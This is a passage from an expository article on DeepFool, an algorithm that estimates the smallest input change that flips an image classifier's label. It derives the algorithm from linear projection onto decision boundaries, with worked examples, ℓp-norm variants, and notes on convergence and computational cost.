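# DeepFool: estimating the smallest adversarial perturbation by projecting onto a linearised decision boundary

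## The smallest change that flips a classifier's answer

DeepFool is an algorithm that estimates how little an input must change before a neural network gives it a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *DeepFool*, which appeared the following year at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The algorithm returns an altered copy of the input that gets a new label, and the length of the alteration is its estimate. Averaging that length over many inputs gives a score for how vulnerable a network is. The score's reliability depends on how close the estimates are to the true smallest changes.

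### Logits and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three for a colour pixel), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a small standard dataset, has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier is a function f that maps each such point to a list of scores, one for each class. These scores are called logits, and are usually then converted into probabilities. The label k(x) of an input x is the class with the highest logit.

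The labels divide the input space into regions. The decision boundary, where these regions meet, is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. It is made up of surfaces, each with one dimension fewer than the input space.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that it crosses this boundary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hardly visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them all as ostriches. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

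*The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a later review by DeepFool's inventors, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), explains the gap by the number of dimensions, d. To flip the classifier's answer, a change in a random direction has to be longer than the best-chosen change by a factor that grows like the square root of d, which is 28 for 784 pixels. An input can therefore be very close to the boundary even though it would have to move much farther in almost any direction to cross it.

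### The minimal perturbation

Write r for the change to the input, the perturbation. The problem that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pose is

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

or in words: of all the perturbations that change the label, find the shortest. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of r.

The perturbation r only has to change the label the network assigns, whether or not that label is correct, and any new label will do. An image that the network already misclassifies therefore still has a positive distance. Many later papers start from the true label instead, which makes the distance zero for such an image. The formula also lets r push a pixel below black or above white, or to a shade that an ordinary image file cannot store. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, leave out the same two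 restrictions. They point out that removing restrictions cannot lengthen the smallest perturbation, so its length is a lower bound on the minimum for real images.

Why is the length of this r the distance to the decision boundary? Brau and colleagues give a short proof for two classes, and it carries over to many. Let g be the logit of the current class minus the highest of the other logits. At x it is positive; wherever another class has won, it is negative. Now suppose that r is minimal but x + r lies strictly beyond the boundary, where g is negative. Go from x to x + r in a straight line. Since g is continuous, it must pass through zero on the way, at some point x + tr with t less than 1. That point is on the boundary, and the perturbation tr that leads to it is shorter than r, which contradicts the assumption. So the minimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, at the point nearest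 to x. (Two classes tie there. The proof counts a tie as a change of label; a working program has to go a hair further.)

The nearest point on the decision boundary depends on the norm used to measure distance. For example, suppose a toy classifier sorts two-pixel images into "dark" and "light". The logit for dark is always 5, and the logit for light is 3a + 4b, where a and b are the brightnesses of the two pixels. The decision boundary is therefore the line 3a + 4b = 5. The input is the all-black image (0, 0).

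The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. Points at equal ℓ2 distance from the input form a circle, and a growing circle first touches the line at (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Points at equal ℓ∞ distance form a square, and a growing square first touches the line at a corner, where both pixels have risen by 5/7, or about 0.714. This second perturbation is slightly longer than the first in Euclidean length, at 1.01, but its ℓ∞ size is smaller than the first's, which is 0.8. The nearest point and its distance depend on the norm even when the classifier and input stay the same, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

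Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had a practical reason for preferring ℓ∞. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. But if a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, changing every pixel by ε, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε.

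### Why an exact answer is out of reach

School geometry is enough to solve the toy example. For a real network, the constraint k(x + r) ≠ k(x) involves the entire network, which makes the problem non-convex, as Fawzi and colleagues note. In a convex problem, any local minimum is also a global minimum. Here, a search can settle on a boundary point that is closer to x than all the boundary points around it, even though another part of the boundary, on the other side of x, is closer still.

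The exact alternative is verification, which decides whether every input within a chosen radius ε of x has the same label as x. If so, the distance is greater than ε, and repeating the test with other radii would narrow down the distance. However, each test can take a long time. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. For these networks, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that deciding whether a set of inputs contains one with a forbidden output is NP-complete. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size.

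Their proof also shows why the problem is hard. If you know which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But thirty units already allow more than a billion on-off patterns, and nobody knows a way to avoid searching through them in the worst case. *Reluplex* (2017) had already claimed that the problem is NP-complete. It also introduced an exact solver and tested it on the networks of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in its NP-completeness proof and repaired them.

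Restricting the problem to simpler networks doesn't make it much easier. The repaired proof extends to networks with one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a proof for networks only four units wide. Approximating the answer with a guarantee is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons when the change is measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates. These are all worst-case results, and an exact solver may well handle a particular small network. But in 2021, Sälzer and Lange wrote that no known exact algorithm scaled to the large networks used in real applications.

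In practice, people search for a small perturbation that flips the label, and call the search procedure an attack. In the earlier example of the black two-pixel image, turning both pixels fully white flips the label with a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.41. This proves that the boundary is at most 1.41 away, though it actually lies at a distance of 1. Every successful attack gives an upper bound of this kind. A guarantee of safety would require a lower bound, which failed searches can't provide, no matter how many there are.

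The error therefore always makes the model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) stresses that when an attack finds only long perturbations, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor, and one cannot tell which from that result alone. An attack can perform poorly because of the software library that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how closely they approached the best perturbations that any tested attack had found. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) in one library's version and 26% in another's.

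### Budgets, curves and hardened models

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In a fixed-budget attack, the user instead sets a maximum perturbation size ε, and the attack searches within that limit for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. The best-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made a standard tool. PGD takes many small steps that increase the network's error, and after each step it moves the result back inside the budget.

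A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly at a given ε. A minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each input, and these distances give the robust accuracy at every budget without running the attack again. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) emphasise this advantage in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Suppose five correctly classified inputs have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Two of the five are still classified correctly at a budget of 0.3, and only one at 0.5. Plotting this share against the budget gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

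The curve matters because two models' curves can cross, and then which model looks better depends on the budget chosen. Scionis and colleagues checked this on models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models at one budget per norm. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

Most of the models on such leaderboards have gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarially perturbed inputs. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into their training data in 2013. Mądry and colleagues later formulated adversarial training as a two-level problem of choosing the network's parameters to minimise the average loss on the worst perturbation within the budget. In their 2017 experiments on MNIST, where an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, an undefended network, meaning one with only ordinary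 training, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. Their adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

The gap persists in newer comparisons. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for a ResNet-50 on a hundred-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection. With ordinary training, the network scored 79.00% on clean images and 45.92% under perturbations of size 0.25. Adversarial training at that size raised accuracy under perturbation to 73.60% without lowering clean accuracy, which was 79.28%. Training against perturbations twelve times as large reduced clean accuracy to 69.88%.

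*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated how much clean accuracy was lost by all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, they lost between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% robust accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The loss of clean accuracy gives developers a reason to leave models undefended, like the networks *DeepFool* first measured.

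### What existed in 2015

Two earlier methods could produce adversarial examples for such networks. Szegedy and colleagues had stated the minimal-perturbation problem two years before, in a version where the attacker picks the new label l in advance. Since they could not solve it exactly, they replaced the hard constraint with a penalty and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the network assigns the label l. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two aims. If c is large, r stays short but the label may not change; if c is small, the label changes but r is longer than it need be. The method therefore solves the whole problem again and again with an optimiser called L-BFGS, looking for the largest c that still works. (The original text has "minimum c", but Fawzi and colleagues restate it as the maximum, which is what the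 formula requires.) With a convex loss this would give the exact answer. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the result is an approximation, usually a good one, at the price of many passes through the network for a single image.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the opposite bargain. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the pixels, once, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

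r = ε · sign(∇J)

For a linear two-class model, this is the most damaging perturbation of its ℓ∞ size. On the toy image, it brightens both pixels equally and, with ε at 5/7, reaches the corner point found above. For a deep network, it is a single step based on the gradient at the original image, which may change immediately away from that point. The attack also has a fixed budget, so it cannot choose ε itself, and its perturbations can be much larger than necessary in ℓ2 norm. Moving all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of 7, however close the boundary was. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the attack could not change every label even with a very large ε.

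This left no good way to measure a large network's robustness. Scoring a model takes distances for thousands of images, so each distance has to be quick to compute, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged the penalty method too slow for large datasets. They judged the one-step method too coarse for comparing models, warning that imprecise estimates can lead to wrong conclusions about which network is more robust. They wanted a method nearly as fast as the one-step method and at least as accurate as the penalty method. DeepFool also uses gradients, but it calculates how far to move as well as in which direction, then repeats the calculation from the new point. The procedure is greedy, and they state that it may not converge to the optimal perturbation. It builds on the linear classifier, for which a formula gives the smallest perturbation.

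## The exact answer for a linear classifier

With two classes, a linear classifier needs only one score:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w holds one weight per pixel, b is a constant called the bias, and w·x is the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by its weight. A positive score f(x) means one label and a negative score the other, so f works like the difference between two logits. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. It is a line for two-pixel images and a flat surface called a hyperplane for larger ones.

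### Why the shortest perturbation runs along w

Adding a perturbation r to the input changes the score by w·r, wherever the input was. To land on the boundary, r must therefore satisfy w·r = −f(x), and many perturbations do. Split any one of them into a part parallel to w and a part perpendicular to w. The perpendicular part adds nothing to w·r, so the parallel part reaches the boundary on its own. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular part only makes r longer. The shortest perturbation has no such part, which means that r = tw for some number t. Then t‖w‖² = −f(x), and so

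r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², with length ‖r‖ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

Adding this r to x gives the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary. In the earlier example of dark and light two-pixel images, the score is the light logit minus the dark one, 3a + 4b − 5. At the black image (0, 0) the score is −5, and w = (3, 4) has length 5. The formula gives r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Because the black image is at the origin, r is also the point where the growing circle touched the line.

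### Many classes and the polyhedron

With more classes, each class k has its own weights and bias, and its logit is f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Let i be the current label. A rival class k draws level with it where f_k − f_i = 0. That difference is again a linear score, with weights w_k − w_i, so the two-class formula applies to it. The distance from x to the hyperplane where the two classes tie is

d_k = (f_i(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_i‖

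or the logit gap divided by the norm of the difference of the two weight vectors.

The region with label i is where f_i is at least as high as every other logit. Each of these conditions holds on one side of a hyperplane, and the region where they all hold is a convex polyhedron, a flat-faced body without dents, which may extend to infinity. A perturbation leaves the polyhedron as soon as it breaks one condition. Breaking condition k takes a perturbation of length at least d_k, so the smallest d_k is the distance to the decision boundary. If l is the class that attains it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the minimal perturbation as

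r = (f_i(x) − f_l(x)) (w_l − w_i) / ‖w_l − w_i‖²

For ten classes, that means computing nine distances and taking the smallest. The problem is non-convex because the outside of a polyhedron is not a convex set. It can still be solved exactly, because the outside is a union of half-spaces, one for each rival class, and a formula gives the distance to each.

The nearest point on another class's hyperplane may lie outside the polyhedron, where a third class already scores higher than the original one. This cannot happen for the nearest hyperplane, because if the straight path to it crossed another hyperplane first, that other hyperplane would be nearer.

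*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry et al., 2026) uses the same distances to bound the robustness of a linear classifier. The distance from x to a hyperplane is at most ‖x‖, the distance from x to the origin, plus |b_i − b_k| / ‖w_i − w_k‖, the distance from the origin to the hyperplane. If the second term is at most λ for every rival class, no input x can be farther than ‖x‖ + λ from the decision boundary. An input reaches this limit only when the differences between the weight vectors point along x. The shortest perturbation then darkens the image all the way to black, which is the origin, and continues for a further distance λ.

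### A runner-up that is farther away

This example has three classes and again uses the black two-pixel image at the origin. Class 1 has weights (0, 0) and bias 2, class 2 has weights (1, 0) and bias 0, and class 3 has weights (3, 4) and bias −3. At the origin each logit equals its class's bias, so the logits are 2, 0 and −3, and the label is class 1.

Class 2 has the second-highest logit, 2 below that of class 1, and class 3's logit is 5 below. Their weight differences from class 1 are (1, 0), of length 1, and (3, 4), of length 5. The distances to the decision boundaries are 2/1 = 2 for class 2 and 5/5 = 1 for class 3, so class 3's boundary is nearer even though its logit is lower. The minimal perturbation is (5/25)·(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). At that point the logits are 2, 0.6 and 2, so classes 1 and 3 tie.

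The example also has a projection that lands outside the polyhedron. The nearest point on class 2's hyperplane is (2, 0), where the logits are 2, 2 and 3, so the classifier outputs class 3 there. The nearest point where class 2 ties for the highest logit is (2, −0.25), which is slightly farther away, at a distance of 2.02. Neither point is a valid image, because brightness runs from 0 to 1. The classifier doesn't assign label 2 to any valid two-pixel image, even though class 2 has the second-highest logit at the origin.

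### Why a confidence gap does not measure vulnerability

The distance to the boundary between two classes is the gap between their logits divided by the rate at which that gap closes as the input moves in the best direction. The gap between the two highest logits is the usual sign of a confident classifier, but it doesn't determine the distance by itself. In the example, class 3 gains 5 units on class 1 for every unit of distance in the best direction, while class 2 gains only 1.

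Multiplying every weight and bias by ten changes the logits to 20, 0 and −30 and raises the probability of class 1 from 88% to almost 100%. The boundaries don't move, so the nearest one is still at distance 1.

For classifiers in general, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a change to the input can flip the label only if the gap between the two largest logits is at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the logits. To apply this bound, they measured how far six mild distortions, such as blur and a slight rotation, moved the logits on a sample of images, and used the results to set a threshold for the gap. The share of images that passed the threshold and still flipped stayed within the chosen limit in all 84 runs. The guarantee covers those distortions on similar images, but not perturbations that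 an attacker chooses.

For an attacker's perturbations, the corresponding quantity is the Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of length d changes the logits by at most Ld, so the label cannot change within a radius of gap/(L√2). *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have a known L, warns that a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

In the three-class example, L is about 5.04, which gives a safe radius of 0.28. This is a correct lower bound on the true distance of 1, but it is loose because it combines the smallest gap, from class 2, with a constant that comes mostly from the steep weights of class 3. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that avoids this by using a separate constant for each pair of classes. Each constant is the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the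 pair's weight vectors in the last layer, multiplied by a bound for all the earlier layers. A linear classifier has no earlier layers, so these constants give the exact distances, 2 and 1.

The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier whose inputs are features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) that the distance formula is exact in the space of these features. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has the same norm for every pair of classes, the formula's denominator is constant, and the gap correctly ranks images by their distance to the boundary in that space.

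Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether ranking images by the gap also ranks them by their distance from the decision boundary in pixel space. They took 32 adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, estimated the ℓ∞ distance of each test image with a minimum-norm attack, and computed the rank correlation between the gap and that distance. A rank correlation is 1 when the two orders agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and only two models fell below 0.68, so for most of these models the gap was a fair guide to which images were fragile.

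On one of the two exceptions, the model with a correlation of 0.28, a threshold that caught 95% of the images with a boundary within 8/255 also flagged 83% of the images without one. On one of the models at 0.85, the same test wrongly flagged 12%. The other exception, at 0.43, had one of the highest robust accuracies of the CIFAR-10 models, so a good robustness score did not rule out a poor correlation. One therefore has to measure distances on a model before trusting its gaps. These results cover only adversarially trained models.

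### Other norms

Pythagoras settled the ℓ2 case, but it is no help with other norms. The ℓp norm of r is

‖r‖_p = (|r_1|^p + … + |r_n|^p)^(1/p)

which is Euclidean length at p = 2 and approaches the largest single change as p grows without limit. The tool for all of these norms is Hölder's inequality, to which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues refer in a footnote:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where q = p/(p − 1)

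The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

In the two-class case, a perturbation that reaches the boundary has |w·r| = |f(x)|. Hölder's inequality then gives ‖r‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, so no perturbation can be shorter than that. It remains to find one that is exactly this long. The two sides of the inequality are equal when each coordinate r_j has a size proportional to |w_j|^(q−1) and all the products w_j r_j have the same sign. Scaling such an r so that w·r = −f(x) gives

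r_j = −f(x) sign(w_j) |w_j|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q

Its ℓp norm is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q, as required. At p = 2 this is the projection formula again.

The exponent q − 1 controls how the perturbation spreads over the pixels. At p = 2 it is 1, and each pixel changes in proportion to its weight. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the change gathers on the pixel with the largest weight. At p = 1 itself the formula no longer works as written, but the answer is to change that pixel alone. As p grows the exponent shrinks to 0, and the weights stop mattering except for their signs. The ℓ∞ step is therefore

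r = −f(x) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

Every pixel with a nonzero weight changes by the same amount, because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change. Once one pixel has changed by some amount, the others can change by as much without increasing the norm.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, derives the direction of the fast gradient sign method from the same inequality. The formula here also gives the size of the change, which the user must choose in the fast gradient sign method.

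For many classes, w becomes w_l − w_i and the ℓ∞ step towards class l is

r = (f_i(x) − f_l(x)) sign(w_l − w_i) / ‖w_l − w_i‖₁

The rule for finding l changes as well, since the dual norm now divides each gap. In the three-class example, the distances from the origin are:

| Rival | Logit gap | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Class 3 | 5 | 5/4 | 1 | 5/7 |

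Class 3 is nearest in all three norms, and the ℓ∞ perturbation is (5/7, 5/7). But the nearest class can depend on the norm. If class 2 had a bias of 1.2, its gap and its distance in every norm would be 0.8. Class 2 would then be nearest in ℓ2, where class 3 is at distance 1, but class 3 would still be nearest in ℓ∞, where its distance is 0.714.

The general formula is older than DeepFool. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. He wanted to fit a plane between two sets of points so as to minimise its total distance from the misclassified points. Finding the best plane is much harder than measuring the distance to a given one, which is easy. He showed that a decision problem related to this fitting task is NP-complete for every ℓp norm with p above 1.

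*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses the same distance formula to train neural networks, replacing the weight vectors with the gradients of the logits. Its loss penalises a training image whose estimated distance to the boundary is less than a target γ, in proportion to the shortfall. For a network, the formula gives only an estimate because the gradients change from point to point, which is also why DeepFool has to repeat its step.

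## The iteration for a nonlinear network

The gradient of a neural network changes from point to point, so a projection computed at the input usually lands short of the true boundary or beyond it. If the label has not changed, DeepFool linearises the network again at the new point and projects again.

### Two classes

With two classes, the network needs only one score f(x), whose sign gives the label. Near a point x_t, linearisation replaces f by the linear function with the same value and gradient there:

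f(x_t + r) ≈ f(x_t) + ∇f(x_t)·r

The gradient ∇f(x_t) takes the place of the weight vector w, and the projection formula for a linear classifier applies unchanged. The two-class algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Start at the input, x_0 = x.
2. Compute the score f(x_t) and its gradient ∇f(x_t).
3. Compute the step r_t = −f(x_t) ∇f(x_t) / ‖∇f(x_t)‖².
4. Move to x_{t+1} = x_t + r_t.
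5. If f still has its original sign there, go back to 2.
6. Otherwise add up all the steps, and multiply the sum by 1 + η, where η = 0.02.

The total perturbation is the vector sum of the steps, so it runs straight from the input to the end point, even if the steps change direction.

As an example, take f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, which is positive outside an ellipse and negative inside it. The ellipse is the decision boundary. At the input (3, 2) the score is 21 and the gradient is (6, 16), whose squared length is 292. The first step is therefore −(21/292)·(6, 16), or about (−0.43, −1.15). The next few go like this:

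| t | x_t | f(x_t) | Length of the step from x_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 21 | 1.229 |
| 1 | (2.57, 0.85) | 5.48 | 0.644 |
| 2 | (2.18, 0.34) | 1.21 | 0.235 |
| 3 | (1.98, 0.21) | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 4 | (1.96, 0.20) | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

The total perturbation is about (−1.04, −1.80), with length 2.08. The point of the ellipse nearest to (3, 2) is about (1.73, 0.51), at a distance of 1.96, so the estimate is 6% too long.

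The score in the table gets very small but stays positive. This f is convex, so its tangent plane lies below it everywhere except at the point of tangency, and where the plane reaches zero, f is still positive. Each step therefore stops just short of the ellipse, and with exact arithmetic the label would never change.

The overshoot is meant to fix this by multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02. This moves the end point to about (1.94, 0.17), where the score is −0.13 and the label has changed, and increases the perturbation's length to 2.12. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the factor because they found that the iteration often converges to a point on the boundary. But their printed algorithm applies it only after the loop has ended, and on the ellipse the loop doesn't end. A working program has to check the label after applying the lengthened perturbation, make each step slightly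 too long, or stop after a fixed number of steps.

Starting inside the ellipse has the opposite effect. At (1, 0) the score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the first step leads to (2.5, 0), well past the boundary at (2, 0). The algorithm stops because the sign of the score has changed, and it has no step that would bring the point back towards the boundary.

### Many classes

With more classes, write i for the label of the original input. At each point x_t, the algorithm computes two things for every rival class k:

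g_k = f_i(x_t) − f_k(x_t)

w_k = ∇f_k(x_t) − ∇f_i(x_t)

The number g_k is the logit gap, and the vector w_k is the direction in which the gap closes fastest. The ratio g_k / ‖w_k‖ estimates the distance to the boundary with class k. The algorithm picks the class l with the smallest ratio and steps to its linearised boundary:

r_t = g_l w_l / ‖w_l‖²

If the network still outputs i, DeepFool recomputes all the gaps and gradients at the new point. Otherwise, it stops and returns the sum of the steps, which the overshoot then lengthens.

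For a linear classifier, the region with label i is a polyhedron. A network's region can have curved walls, and each round of the algorithm replaces it by a polyhedron whose walls come from the gradients at x_t. (In the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues print for this polyhedron, x has to mean the displacement from x_t, not the point itself. The algorithm is correct as printed.)

The label i stays fixed, but the algorithm chooses l again at every step. It can move towards one class at first and another later, and the final label may be a third class that it never targeted.

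The algorithm divides the gap by the norm of w_l to choose the class, but by the squared norm to compute the step. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) gives the squared norm for both in its prose, though its listing of the algorithm is correct. Using the squared norm for the choice can select the wrong class. Suppose class 2 has a gap of 0.8 and a gradient difference of length 1, and class 3 has a gap of 5 and a gradient difference of length 5. Class 2 is nearer, at a distance of 0.8 against 1, but dividing by the squared norms gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the algorithm would choose class 3.

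For other norms, only these two formulas change, in the same way as for a linear classifier. On the ellipse, the ℓ∞ version starts with a step of 21/22, about 0.95, in both coordinates. Three more steps of 0.37, 0.08 and 0.004 bring the total to 1.4 and the point to (1.6, 0.6). In this example, the total equals the exact ℓ∞ distance because both partial derivatives stay positive along the path, so every step goes in the same diagonal direction, towards the point where a growing square centred on (3, 2) first touches the ellipse. The ℓ2 path bends because the gradient changes direction.

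### What a step costs

At each step, DeepFool computes a gradient for every class it considers, including the current one. This takes ten backward passes through the network for ten classes and a thousand for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD usually computes only the gradient of the loss at each step.

Programs avoid most of this work by testing only the classes with the highest logits. For example, *deepfool.py*, a third-party copy of what appears to be the inventors' own PyTorch program, ranks the classes once, at the original image, and keeps the current label and the next nine classes. On ImageNet this reduces the gradients per step from 1,000 to 10. Foolbox, a library of attacks, also considers ten classes by default. According to its documentation, a small number is usually sufficient and much faster.

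A class with a low logit can have the nearest boundary. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with logits 2, 0 and −3 at the black image, the third class has the nearest boundary, at distance 1. A program that kept only the top two classes would project onto the boundary with class 2, at distance 2. The label would change there, so the program would report success with an estimate twice the smallest distance. The shortcut can make the estimate less tight, but the perturbation is still valid.

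The iteration takes few steps, fewer than three on average in the experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found averages of between 1.6 and 1.9 steps for two ordinary ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, on reduced versions of the dataset. When they standardised the inputs for ResNet-50 (subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation), the average on one dataset rose from 1.87 to 2.58.

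DeepFool is fast because it needs so few steps, even though each step takes a lot of computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds for one MNIST digit, compared with 20 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than 4 seconds for the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues.

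Running DeepFool on many images in parallel is more complicated because some images change label after one step and others need several. The *Adversarial Library* (2025), a collection of attacks for PyTorch, added a parallel version in February 2025 that stops separately for each image. The inventors' MATLAB and Python code is no longer in development, and C4DT (2019), a showcase of research software, lists it as inactive.

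### Newton's method with too many unknowns

To solve f(x) = 0 in one unknown, Newton's method replaces f with its tangent at x and moves to the point where the tangent is zero, x − f(x)/f′(x). An image classifier gives one equation in hundreds or thousands of unknowns, so the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, which form a hyperplane. The normal flow method moves to the solution closest to the current point. Its step is normal (perpendicular) to the surface on which f keeps its current value.

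That is the two-class step of DeepFool, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out. They add that it can also be seen as gradient descent with an adaptive step size. For more than two classes, they compare it to sequential convex programming, a family of methods that linearise the constraints of an optimisation problem at each iteration.

Normal flow is a method for solving an equation, whereas finding the minimal perturbation is a minimisation problem. The original input x_0 only sets the starting point, because the formula for each step r_t uses only the score and the gradient at x_t. Each step is the shortest way from x_t to the linearised boundary, but the method does nothing to keep the sum of the steps short.

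Newton's method is fast near a solution, and the same argument works here. Let s_t be the length of the step r_t. Suppose that the gradient of f is β-Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most βs over a distance s. The linearisation is then wrong by at most βs²/2 at distance s. After a step of length s_t the linearised score is exactly zero, so the true score satisfies

|f(x_{t+1})| ≤ (β/2) s_t²

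The next step has length |f(x_{t+1})| / ‖∇f(x_{t+1})‖. If the gradient never has a norm below ζ in the region of interest, then

s_{t+1} ≤ (β / 2ζ) s_t²

Each step is at most a constant times the square of the one before. For the ellipse, β is 8 and the gradient's norm is at least 4 everywhere on or outside the boundary, so the constant is 1. In the table, the step after 0.644 is 0.235, which is below 0.644² = 0.414, and the next is 0.023, which is below 0.235² = 0.055. The bound guarantees that the steps shrink once one of them is shorter than 2ζ/β, which is 1 here. The first step, 1.229, is too long for the guarantee to apply, but the iteration converged anyway, and the guarantee applies from the second step on.

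*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) turns this argument into a proposition. It assumes that a ball of radius ε around the input contains a boundary point, that the gradient is β-Lipschitz, and that the gradient's norm is at least ζ inside the ball. It states that DeepFool's iterations converge to a point on the decision boundary if ε < (ζ/β)². But the proof in the appendix derives convergence from βε/ζ² < 1, or ε < ζ²/β, which is the same condition only when β is 1.

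Neither condition can be quite right, because each depends on the choice of units. The radius ε is a length, as is ζ/β, but (ζ/β)² is a squared length. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 can therefore change whether the printed condition holds for the same classifier. Multiplying all logits by ten changes the other condition but leaves DeepFool's steps the same.

The iteration either crosses the boundary or converges to it if ε ≤ ζ/(2β) and the assumptions about the gradient hold within 2ε of the input. The first step is then at most ε + βε²/(2ζ), which is no more than 1.25ε. By the bound on successive steps, each later step is less than a third as long as the one before it. The whole path is therefore shorter than 1.82ε, so it stays in the region where the assumptions hold.

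The boundary point that the iteration reaches need not be the nearest one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that their proposition does not establish that the final perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, as a minimal perturbation must be. On the ellipse, the iteration converges to a boundary point that is not the nearest.

Many networks also fail to meet the assumptions. A ReLU network's gradient isn't Lipschitz, because it jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. But the network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches, so a step that ends before any switch lands exactly on the boundary between the two classes, and no bound is needed. Steps that cross many switches have no such guarantee.

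### Why the scores must be logits

The original paper calls f_k(x) the output for class k, which could mean the logit or the probability. Both give the same labels and decision boundary, but their gradients, which DeepFool also uses, differ greatly.

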